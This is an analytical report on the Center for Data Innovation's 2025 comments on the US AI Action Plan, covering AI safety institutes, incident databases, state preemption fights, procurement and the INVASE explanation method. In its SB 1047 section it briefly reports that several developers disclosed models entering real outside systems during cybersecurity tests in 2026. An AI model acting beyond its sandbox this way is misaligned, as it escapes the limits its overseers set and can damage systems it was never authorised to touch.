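# ITIF's March 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan

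## The request for comments and the seven recommendations

On 14 March 2025 the Center for Data Innovation sent the White House twelve pages of advice on artificial intelligence policy. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, and Hodan Omaar (2025), the Center's senior policy manager, signed the document. The White House had asked the public what to include in an "AI Action Plan", which President Trump had ordered in his first week back in office. Omaar made seven recommendations, ranging from faster use of AI in American industry to partnerships with African governments. The administration issued its plan on 23 July 2025.

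### How the request came about

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to produce a plan to achieve this.

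The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) followed on 6 February. The foundation published this notice inviting public comment on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which ran the exercise. Anyone could submit one response of up to 15 pages by 15 March. Officials suggested about twenty subjects, including chips, data centres, energy, open-source development, procurement, export controls, intellectual property and safety standards, and encouraged respondents to propose concrete actions.

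One stated purpose of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and the request for comments blamed Biden's order for imposing such requirements. Respondents who wanted stricter rules therefore had to argue against a premise of the request. Each response also had to include a set statement letting the government reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution", which appears in Omaar's cover letter.

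### ITIF, the Center and their funders

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and led it for two decades. Daniel Castro took over in May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). Castro had earlier directed the Center. In the submission, Omaar cites Castro's papers for two of its more contentious parts, the criticism of export controls and the call for a national register of AI failures.

ITIF says that innovation is "almost always a force for good", that economic policy should aim to raise income per head, and that companies of every size should compete under relatively few restrictions. It also wants government to fund research and skills and to adopt new technology itself. The submission is therefore only partly deregulatory. In its twelve pages, Omaar opposed restrictive rules but also asked for a new federal body to pay for datasets, a fully staffed White House office to promote AI, and the continuation of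 the government's AI Safety Institute.

Companies, foundations and individuals fund this work. ITIF's *Our Supporters* names the donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The list includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, the chipmakers Intel, Qualcomm, Samsung and TSMC, and the chip industry's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, but not OpenAI. It gives no amounts and covers only one year, so it does not show how much any company was giving when Omaar wrote the comments.

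Critics have pointed to the overlap between ITIF's donors and its positions. In 2021 ITIF and twelve other groups signed a letter urging a House committee to reject two antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology platforms. Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* found that nearly all the signatories had received money from the affected companies, which the letter had not mentioned. It named Amazon, Facebook and Google as ITIF's funders. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* argues more broadly that groups with technology money often amplify the companies' views. ITIF says, though not in reply to either critic, that it follows an internal code of ethics that includes editorial independence, and that it chooses issues based on its own goals and values.

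The donor list establishes an interest, but it doesn't show that the interest shaped the text, since companies may well fund ITIF because it already agreed with them. The donors also want different things. Anthropic, in a statement reprinted in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*, asked the administration to maintain strong export controls. Nvidia makes the chips that those controls keep out of China, so no position on export controls could have pleased both companies.

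### The seven recommendations

| | Recommendation | Body that the Center addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up the adoption of AI across the economy and in government | Federal agencies in general; the National AI Initiative Office |
| 2 | Use AI to modernise systems such as healthcare, disaster response and supply chains | Federal agencies in general |
| 3 | Shift export policy towards winning markets, while keeping targeted restrictions | Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Department of Commerce |
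| 4 | Create a National Data Foundation to fund datasets that are ready for AI | None; this would be a new institution |
| 5 | Write standard contract terms for government purchases of AI | Office of Management and Budget |
| 6 | Turn federal AI safety work towards how systems perform once in use | AI Safety Institute, at the standards agency NIST |
| 7 | Build AI partnerships with African nations and support open-source AI | None named |

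Only four of the seven recommendations assign work to a specific existing office. Because the plan is made up of instructions to agencies, an official drafting it could copy the fifth recommendation almost word for word, but someone would first have to decide who should be responsible for the second or the seventh.

Little of this was new in March 2025. Ten of the submission's 22 footnotes cite the Center's own earlier publications, the oldest of them a 2018 paper calling for a national AI strategy. The proposals for standard contract terms, an incident database and testing after release had all appeared in 2024. Citing one's own work is common in such comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI notices and found that commenters of every type cited themselves, though a small cluster of organisations made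 more than half of the self-citations.

The submission lacks some things that a reader might expect. The Center did not ask for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law on the same matter. Omaar warned of conflicting state laws but proposed better federal standards as the remedy, and the Center took up preemption only two months later. The submission has no budget figures, even for the National Data Foundation or the office that Omaar wanted "fully resourced". It also has nothing on supplying electricity to data centres or on permits to build them.

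That last gap sets the Center apart from many of the best-known respondents. According to Just Security's *US AI Action Plan*, a round-up of leading submissions, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Center for a New American Security and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, pressed for energy and infrastructure reform. Anthropic wanted 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable explicitly asked for preemption. The round-up is less reliable on the Center, which it places among the groups urging investment in workforce training and among those defending fair use of copyrighted data, because Omaar requested neither.

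### Ten thousand responses

The government published 10,068 responses in April 2025. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, compiled them in a searchable database and described them in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, about 93%. Most of these were very short and hostile, around 40% were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym, and about 95% concerned AI and copyright, often the effect on artists. The Center's submission does not discuss copyright.

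IFP selected 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, used 755. Both figures probably come from the same set, since subtracting IFP's count of individual submissions from the total leaves exactly 755. If so, IFP excluded 34 submissions from that set.

IFP used AI to extract 4,784 separate recommendations from the organisations' submissions, an average of between six and seven per organisation. The software tagged each recommendation with at least one of 20 topics and, where the text named it, the part of government that was supposed to act. Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 recommendations, government procurement for 476 and export controls for 194. These counts overlap, because one recommendation can carry several tags. They are also approximate, and IFP gave no error rate. For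 comparison, Tran and colleagues had a language model find the citations in public comments and checked its work against documents they had marked up by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale that penalises both missed and spurious items, where 1 is perfect. That task was different and arguably easier, since citations are more clearly defined than recommendations. The database is useful for showing which subjects attracted many recommendations, but small differences between its totals mean little.

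The Department of Commerce received the most recommendations, about 12%. NIST and its AI Safety Institute together received about 8% of those that named an addressee. Two of the four offices the Center singled out belong to Commerce, so its choice was conventional in that respect.

### The Action Plan and the question of influence

OSTP director Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed the plan. It has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. A Georgetown University archive reproduces the text as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Each subject has a paragraph or two of reasoning, followed by a list headed "Recommended Policy Actions", most of them assigned to a lead agency. The White House said the plan had over 90 actions. The Wilson Center's *America’s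 AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103, presumably because its auditors split some that the White House had counted together.

The plan is advisory and, as IAPP explained, has no direct authority even over federal agencies. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it that do bind them, on data centre permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government. Everything else depends on agencies choosing to act, and many of the actions are modest enough to complete with a memo. The plan's first item called for OSTP to issue another request for information, this time on federal rules that hinder AI, and OSTP did so in September 2025. The Wilson Center counted seven of the 103 actions as complete at 27 August 2026, 54 as partly carried out and nine as under way. It could not verify progress on the other 33 from public sources.

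The Center welcomed the plan. In *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Meets the Moment*, Omaar wrote that the administration was "serious about winning the global AI race". She praised the plan for removing regulatory friction, promoting exports and supporting infrastructure, which her own submission had left out. In her second paragraph, she wrote that Americans would back these efforts only if they saw results in daily life, such as lower energy bills, better healthcare and faster disaster response, and that the plan's success would depend on whether its programmes delivered them. The next day the White House published a long list of endorsements that quoted Omaar's first paragraph in full but left out the second.

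A match between the submission and the plan does not establish that the recommendation came from the Center. In that list of endorsements, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response to OSTP, the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors found several of its own, and the Business Software Alliance said the plan advanced its key recommendations on AI talent. They could all be right, because respondents asked for many of the same things. For instance, the Center, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology each proposed national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The request also let officials borrow text without attribution, so the plan does not credit recommendations to particular respondents.

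ITIF's comments may also have had no influence on the plan. Trump's order and the request had set its direction before any comments arrived, and ITIF already favoured light regulation and rapid adoption, so it was bound to agree with much of the result. The administration was also willing to disregard what commenters asked for. IAPP found that few organisations had raised "woke AI", which became a priority of the plan, while the plan did not take up common requests on copyright, federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses.

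Research on federal rulemaking gives some reason for caution, though that process is more formal. An agency proposing a binding rule must by law consider the comments it receives, whereas OSTP had only promised to consider them for a plan. Even for binding rules, the evidence is mixed. Tran and colleagues review studies by the political scientist Susan Yackee and others which find that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence. They also cite large computational studies that find at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. In one analysis of 854 rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

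ITIF had a plausible channel to the drafters. Before Kratsios ran OSTP, he commended ITIF's "in-depth, objective analysis" in an endorsement that it still displays. This makes it more likely that someone in the office read the submission, but doesn't show what they did with it. On the same page, ITIF lists its past successes, mostly policies that resembled its proposals, such as an order that "echoed" its call and a law that "reflected" its recommendation. ITIF may sometimes have influenced these policies, but several hundred organisations could point to similar resemblances when the Action Plan was published in July 2025.

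Better evidence would be a drafter's own account, or an idea in the plan that hardly anyone else had proposed. Among the seven recommendations, the National Data Foundation is the obvious candidate, since no one else in Just Security's round-up proposes it. For the more familiar ideas, even closely matching wording would prove little, because the Center had been publishing them for a year or more and an official could have picked them up without reading the submission.

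## Federal safety standards and state AI laws

The incident database, which several respondents requested, is part of the Center's sixth recommendation, on the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Biden administration set up AISI inside NIST in 2023 to develop tests and standards for AI, but it had no power to make rules. Omaar asked the new administration to keep the institute but change what it worked on.

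### How federal evidence would restrain the states

Until then AISI had mostly developed technical benchmarks and supported pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of models before release. Omaar accepted that this work "has value" but wanted AISI to concentrate on post-deployment evaluation, which measures how a model performs and fails once people are using it. Omaar also proposed that AISI set up two national databases, one of incidents in which AI systems had failed and one of known weaknesses in models. Under the proposal, AISI would also help develop open-source tools for testing and securing AI, as the National Security Agency had done for operating systems with SELinux.

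Omaar argued that states were legislating because the federal government had given them no foundation to work from, and that businesses would end up with conflicting requirements. She expected that if AISI collected evidence of how AI actually performs, lawmakers could base regulation on it instead of on "speculative worst-case scenarios", and there would be less need for a patchwork of state laws.

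That last step is doubtful because it depends on states legislating mainly for lack of evidence, and a legislature may instead want to make something compulsory. AISI's standards were voluntary, so a state that wanted audits or incident reports from every large developer would still have needed a law. Better evidence could also lead to more legislation, since sponsors could cite a public list of AI failures in support of their bills.

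Omaar named three existing systems as models for the databases:

- Medical devices: manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports. A report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm.
- Aviation: aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and some serious incidents. Its investigators look for the probable cause and recommend changes, but they can't impose them.
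- Software: NIST's National Vulnerability Database takes publicly disclosed flaws, each with a standard identifier, and adds details such as a severity score. Most of the flaws come from software companies and independent researchers.

The first two depend on a legal duty to report. Omaar didn't say who would have to report to AISI or what would happen to a company that didn't, and AISI could not have compelled anyone. A voluntary incident database would probably get most of its reports from companies that were already careful. The vulnerability database looks easier to build, because outsiders can find and submit weaknesses without the developer's help and NIST already runs a similar database for software.

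### California's SB 1047

Omaar's main example of bad state legislation was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. She wrote that it tried to regulate AI risk "based entirely on pre-deployment assessments" and would have required developers to predict a model's harms before training began.

The text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) doesn't support the word "entirely". The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and it aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had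 to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.

After release, developers still had to re-evaluate their safeguards every year, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and send the state attorney general a yearly statement of compliance for as long as the model stayed in use. They also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. Reportable incidents included theft of a model's parameters and a model acting without a user's request.

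Omaar's criticism of the bill's balance had some merit. Its heaviest duties applied before release, and writing a protocol before training requires some guessing about what the model will be able to do. The audits would have checked compliance with the act, not how well a system works in a hospital or a bank. But the bill would have legally required incident reports, which her own proposal did not, and those reports would have supplied some of the evidence she wanted AISI to collect.

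The bill also required developers to consider AISI's guidance. So California's legislators intended to build on federal standards, which is some evidence that such standards would not make state laws unnecessary.

Events in 2026 have weakened the case for putting post-deployment evidence first. Several developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in internal tests. The intrusions arose from the testing itself, and Astra had no deployment to study. An incident database could still have recorded both, so these events count more against Omaar's order of priorities than against her support for such databases.

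### What other respondents wanted

Most of the prominent respondents wanted AISI or something like it to survive, but for different purposes. In the submissions quoted by Just Security, Anthropic asked the government to preserve the institute and build on its agreements with AI companies to test models for national security risks. Anthropic cited its own finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting aspects of biological weapons development. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" AISI as a single point of contact between companies and the government, under a voluntary partnership. Google wanted federal evaluation in areas where the government has special expertise, and it opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets.

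Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable also differed from the Center in asking for preemption. Google wanted to preempt state laws affecting frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems). The Business Roundtable cited its members' experience with differing state privacy laws.

On incidents, Just Security's summary credits the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with proposing the same two databases as Omaar, but the passages it quotes are narrower. CNAS wanted a central reporting system so that the government could investigate incidents and update its tests. CSET wanted to require reports only from federal agencies using AI in sensitive work, such as delivering public services or predicting reoffending. CSET's proposal would have been easier to start than Omaar's because the White House can give orders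 to agencies.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, asked NIST to work on privacy harms, discrimination and systems that don't work as intended, as well as weapons risks. CDT and Omaar disagree about much else, but both asked officials to pay more attention to how AI affects people now.

In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard study, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) tried to map these divisions across all the public responses. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the full set by respondent type and "worldview", giving each response up to two of six worldview labels. In a trial comparing Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the models' labels matched for about 99% of respondent types and 85% of worldviews. The software discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The remaining responses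 included 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society".

Carvão and colleagues call preemption "a defining fault line between industry and civil society". Industry wanted one national framework, while civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. This finding rests on the close reading, since none of the six worldview labels covers preemption. The civil society category is also broad, taking in individuals, think tanks, banks and every trade association, including the US Chamber of Commerce and others that support preemption. The Center would fall into it too. The study is good evidence that technology companies and rights groups disagreed, but its "civil society" category had no single position.

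### What the Action Plan took up

| Omaar's request | Provision in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Keep AISI | Kept, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Move towards post-deployment evaluation | Some testbeds in real-world settings; CAISI's frontier testing is for national security risks |
| Incident database | None; standards and playbooks for incident response |
| Vulnerability database | None; agencies share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels |
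| Open-source testing tools | No specific programme |

AISI had become CAISI by the time the plan came out in July 2025. According to the text in AGORA, CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to look for backdoors and foreign influence in models from rival countries. This role is closer to the one Anthropic requested than to the one Omaar requested.

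The plan also called for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about threats to AI systems. The centre would help its participants defend themselves, but neither it nor anything else in the plan would give state legislators or researchers a public record of what has gone wrong. The plan therefore lacked the part of Omaar's proposal most likely to inform state lawmakers.

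The AI Action Plan recommends that agencies with discretionary AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit grants where state rules might make the money less effective. It also says the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. It defines neither "prudent" nor "burdensome", which leaves each agency to decide what they mean. The plan also calls for the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules obstruct the commission's work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this approach as a more limited version of preemption. State laws would remain valid, but states might lose federal money by keeping them.

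### The Center's move to preemption

By then the Center had gone further than the plan by supporting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which House Republicans proposed in May 2025. In *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, Omaar called restraint the most powerful AI policy Congress could enact. She cited more than a thousand AI bills introduced in the states that year and argued that a pause would give Congress time to set a national direction.

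Omaar made the same complaint about conflicting laws in May as in March, but her reasoning had changed. In March she had blamed state legislation on a lack of federal groundwork and asked AISI to provide that groundwork. In May she wanted Congress to stop the states first and rely on existing laws in the meantime, and her statement did not mention AISI.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Castro, quoted in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), called the vote a major setback and urged Congress to try again with a separate bill. Republican leaders instead considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that November. Reason (2025) reported opposition from Republicans who saw preemption as federal overreach, and doubted that a separate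 bill could win the 60 Senate votes it would need.

During that second attempt, Castro (2025) answered 15 objections in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*. One was that Congress should not override the states before passing a law of its own. He replied that preemption would force everyone to negotiate, because campaigners could no longer take their proposals to the friendliest state. This argument holds for campaigners who want more rules. But a company content with existing law would have less reason to negotiate once state laws were preempted, and could benefit from letting the talks fail.

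In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sought a national framework for AI, and the Center supported it. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the main decision stayed with Congress.

### The arguments and the evidence on cost

Castro's strongest argument is that a design rule in one large state can affect people in other states, who have no vote there, because developers usually offer the same model nationwide. He gives the example of a state dictating how chatbots discuss abortion or race. Congress can also weigh national security and competition with China, which a state legislature has little reason to consider.

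Castro would let states keep their general laws on discrimination, fraud and consumer protection, and regulate particular uses of AI, such as in schools or by the police. They would lose only the power to control how developers build it. That line is reasonable in principle, but the Center for Data Innovation has trouble following it. Castro gave Colorado's rules on algorithmic fairness as an example of what preemption should prevent. In August 2026, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, by his colleague Michelle Lopes Maldonado, classed Colorado's newer statute on automated decisions among the rules that govern how people use a system.

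The best counterargument is that existing law mostly acts after someone has been hurt. Carvão and colleagues note that lawsuits presuppose a harm, and that society may prefer to prevent some harms altogether. A fraud statute doesn't require a developer to report that someone has stolen its model. California's later frontier law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If Congress overrode such a law without replacing it, the reporting duty would disappear.

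It is hard to find out how much the patchwork of state laws costs. The Center warned of higher costs or compliance burdens in its statements of May, July and November 2025, but gave no figure in any of them. Much of the other testimony comes from companies that would have to comply, their trade associations, and investors such as True Ventures, which warned of a "50-state AI regulatory morass". Technology companies also fund ITIF. These groups are well placed to know what compliance costs, but they also have a reason to stress it, and without a figure nobody can compare the cost with the harms the laws might prevent.

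The opposing evidence is no better. The California Attorney General (2025) pointed out that the state is home to 32 of the 50 top AI companies despite its technology rules. This shows that regulation and a large industry can coexist, but not how the industry would have fared without the rules. The attorney general was also defending the state's own powers.

Maldonado's article weakens the idea of 50 conflicting rulebooks, at least for frontier models. New York amended its law in March 2026 to adopt California's language on which models it covers, and Illinois used the same language. California also reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so Castro's warning that small companies would be "crushed" hardly applies there. The warning applies more to laws on the use of AI, which can cover any business that buys a system.

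### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set federal rules in exchange for preempting state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption would last three years, compared with ten under the failed moratorium.

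In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would override so much state law. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

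On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would create the legal duty to report that Omaar's incident database had lacked. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) urged Congress not to let the dispute over preemption block such legislation.

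The Center's position on safety rules had softened by then, though it still opposed broad ones. Maldonado accepted "exceptional regulation" for a small number of very capable models and asked Congress to have CAISI define them by their capabilities. She argued that the usual threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover far too many models; one projection put the number above 200 by 2030. Audits and reporting duties for the harmless ones would, she argued, be a "compliance tax".

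In September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction, Castro replied in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He saw no empirical basis for putting a probability on extinction. But he supported testing for dangerous capabilities, better containment and monitoring, which gives pre-release work more weight than Omaar had given it in 2025. In November, in the center's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, he backed more federal money for safety research and support for CAISI, the institute that Omaar had asked Trump to preserve. It had by then been renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

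That same month the FRONTIER Act shifted to a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. This answers Haworth's objection to a ceiling and makes the bill easier for defenders of state law to accept. But it leaves out most of what the Center had wanted from preemption since May 2025, because developers could still face stricter rules that differ from state to state.

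## Adoption, procurement, data and research funding

Omaar wanted AISI to study AI in use, and four of her other recommendations also concern adoption. She argued that better models do little good until hospitals, factories and government offices use them. The government could speed up adoption by planning for it, buying AI itself, funding research and supplying data.

### Planning for adoption

Omaar asked the administration to make rapid AI adoption the "cornerstone" of its policy. Agencies would work with industry on a strategy for each sector and remove rules that unnecessarily held it back. They would also set "grand challenges", ambitious goals for what AI should do in an industry. She proposed one challenge for industrial robots and another for energy and transport, but gave no target, deadline or prize for either.

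The National AI Initiative Office, which dates from Trump's first term, would lead the effort once it had enough staff and money and a clear mandate. Omaar based the approach on Britain's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method, in which officials continuously look for promising uses of AI, test them in public services and expand the ones that work. A pilot can limit the money lost on a failed project, but only if someone measures the results and is willing to stop it, and Omaar didn't say who in the federal government would do that.

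She cited China's "lights-out" factories, which run around the clock without human workers, as evidence that policy can speed adoption. Her example was a Xiaomi smartphone factory. She called China's approach "concrete proof of what proactive policy can achieve".

The Xiaomi factory doesn't prove that Chinese policy drove automation, because Omaar named no subsidy, tax break or order that led Xiaomi to build it. A company making huge numbers of near-identical phones has good commercial reasons to automate anyway. To show that policy made the difference, she would have needed to compare similar firms with and without state support, or the same industry before and after a programme began. Chinese policy may well have helped, but one factory isn't enough evidence to show that it did. Omaar blamed high costs and difficult integration for the slow spread of robots in American industry, and an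 unfunded grand challenge would do little to reduce those costs.

### Discovery and "structural transformation"

The second recommendation distinguishes AI for discovery, which might produce a new drug or material, or a better weather model, from AI for "structural transformation", which would improve the systems that use these discoveries. Examples of the latter include allocating scarce hospital resources, planning disaster relief and running supply chains. Omaar supported both but thought structural transformation might help people sooner, since a hospital can run better with the medicines it already has.

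She also argued that investors would neglect delivery. They can profit from a new drug, but they have less to gain from fixing a bureaucratic, heavily regulated system, and past reforms had tended not to last. This argument is convincing for disaster response, where the government is the main customer, but less so for health administration. Omaar cited an estimate that administration takes nearly a third of US health spending, so a company that could reduce it would have many customers.

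In Omaar's own example, a private company was already using AI for this purpose. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in a fall and went to a nursing home for rehabilitation. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used a model called nH Predict to decide how long to cover his care, and allegedly stopped paying too soon. Omaar argued for repairing such systems, because ignoring the fault would harm more patients and abandoning AI would keep the old inefficiencies.

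The problem here was the insurer's incentives, not a lack of investment. An insurer saves money when payments end early, while the patient bears most of the consequences of a mistake. The market may therefore pay for AI that serves the wrong goal, and public research won't change that unless someone also changes those incentives.

### How INVASE works, and what it leaves open

Omaar's proposed repair was more research into methods like INVASE, which she said "ensures" that models such as UnitedHealthcare's make fair, accurate and interpretable decisions. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, describe a way to pick out, for each individual case, the inputs that matter most to the outcome. They train three neural networks:

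1. A selector reads the full record, such as a patient's age, injury and medical history, and gives each input a probability of being kept. The program then draws a set of inputs using those probabilities and blanks out the rest.
2. A predictor tries to predict the outcome from the inputs that remain.
3. A baseline network makes the same prediction from the full record. Its score gives the selector a steadier standard to learn from.

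Training pushes the selector towards choices that score well, on average, on

$$\log q(y \mid x_S) - \lambda |S|$$

Here $x_S$ is the set of inputs kept, $q$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the actual outcome $y$, $|S|$ is the number of inputs kept, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each input kept. The selector therefore searches for the smallest set of inputs that still predicts the outcome well.

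Omaar describes INVASE as checking the selected inputs against the output of the model under review. But *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the method's predictor learns from the true outcomes in the data, not from another model's output. An auditor could substitute nH Predict's output, but would need it for many patients. Omaar is right that nobody would have to examine the model's internals, but the insurer would probably have to hand over its records.

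A more serious problem is that the selector can encode the answer in its choice of inputs. Suppose nH Predict gave only two answers, "continue" and "stop". The selector sees the whole record, so it could work out the answer, then keep only the patient's age for every "continue" and only the injury for every "stop". The predictor would learn to infer the answer from which input was kept, regardless of its value. The pair would score almost perfectly without explaining any of nH Predict's answers.

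*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that this strategy scores best when the outcome follows exactly from the inputs and there are at least as many inputs as possible outcomes. The optimal selector then keeps at most one input. A model that always gives the same answer to the same record meets the first condition. In the paper's demonstration, a closely related method called L2X identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel.

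They also show that such methods can leave out an input that decides which other inputs matter. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether doctors should rely on a heart scan or a chest X-ray. The explanation could list the scan and omit the blood test. Jethani and colleagues propose checking for these faults with a separate predictor, which can't learn the selector's code because it is trained on randomly chosen inputs.

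Even an accurate list of nH Predict's inputs wouldn't settle Lokken's case. It might include his age and fractures, which sound relevant, but a reviewer would also need the terms of his cover and evidence of how similar patients recovered to know whether the tool allowed him enough time. Fairness is a separate question, because an input that looks harmless can stand in for income or race. INVASE had existed since 2018, so the problem by 2025 was less a lack of research than a lack of anyone with the power to make an insurer use it.

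### A foundation for data

Omaar's fourth recommendation was a National Data Foundation, modelled on the National Science Foundation (NSF). It would pay for new datasets in fields such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing, and put existing federal data into forms AI developers can use. It would also fund tools for analysing sensitive data without exposing it, and help companies, researchers and agencies pool their data.

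Omaar contrasted this with Britain's planned National Data Library, which she described as a catalogue of data that public bodies already hold. A catalogue helps people find existing data, but she thought that in many important fields neither the US government nor private industry had good data to find.

That difference is real, but she didn't say who could use a dataset that the foundation had paid a private company to build. If only that company could use it, taxpayers would be subsidising it against its competitors. But few companies would offer their most valuable data if they had to share all of it. The foundation would also need money from Congress, so the White House couldn't have set it up through the Action Plan alone.

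### Standard contracts

The government is a large customer, and Omaar wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write voluntary standard terms for buying AI. She gave three reasons. Agencies and vendors lacked common definitions for basic licensing terms, which made agreements harder to reach. Federal AI contracts went largely to companies in Virginia and New York that already knew the procurement system. Without American terms, agencies might default to clauses written for the European Union.

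Standard terms would plausibly help small vendors, because the legal work of negotiating a contract costs a start-up proportionally more than a large contractor. But standard terms wouldn't remove other barriers, such as security approval.

The argument about the European clauses is weaker. Omaar objected to a clause requiring datasets to be relevant, representative, error-free and complete, which she said was often impossible. But the EU's AI Act requires error-free and complete data only as far as possible, and only in high-risk systems. Omaar also gave no example of an American agency using the European clauses.

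Speed was not the only concern among respondents. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) warned of tax dollars wasted on "snake oil" tools, and of people wrongly losing benefits or becoming targets of the police. Agencies had reported 2,133 uses of AI in 2024, three times as many as the year before by its account. It asked for six practices:

- risk assessment
- testing before and after release
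- central oversight
- privacy and security protections
- public consultation
- disclosure

Standard contracts could also have served this purpose, for example by letting an agency cancel a tool that failed its tests, but Omaar presented them mainly as a way to buy faster.

OpenAI and Anthropic also pressed for faster federal adoption of AI. OpenAI wanted quicker security approval for AI tools, and Anthropic wanted agencies to find every task in which staff handle text, images, audio or video, and support it with AI. Both companies sell such tools, so CDT's warning is a useful check on their requests.

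### Research money

Omaar's March requests for research funding were narrow. She wanted research and development on AI that improves existing systems, and named healthcare administration, disaster response and industrial supply chains. She also wanted the new foundation to fund datasets and privacy tools. She named no sum anywhere in the submission and did not say whether the money should be new or come from existing programmes.

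On 29 May 2025 the Center answered a separate request for comments, this one on the national AI research plan. Omaar (2025) again gave no dollar figure. She asked officials to make "unlocking AI" the goal of federal research because she thought the existing plan focused too much on preventing harm. She also wanted research into which design choices produce the results an organisation needs. For example, the Veterans Health Administration was piloting a chatbot for diabetic patients that looks up documents before it answers. Researchers had published many ways to make such a system more reliable, but little on which mattered most. This proposal is better than INVASE because it starts from how well the system performs.

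The third request was for research on producing data. Omaar cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developers could use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. AI-generated text could fill the gap, but it tends to lose rare cases and repeat errors, so she wanted studies of how to mix it safely with real data. She didn't mention the National Data Foundation.

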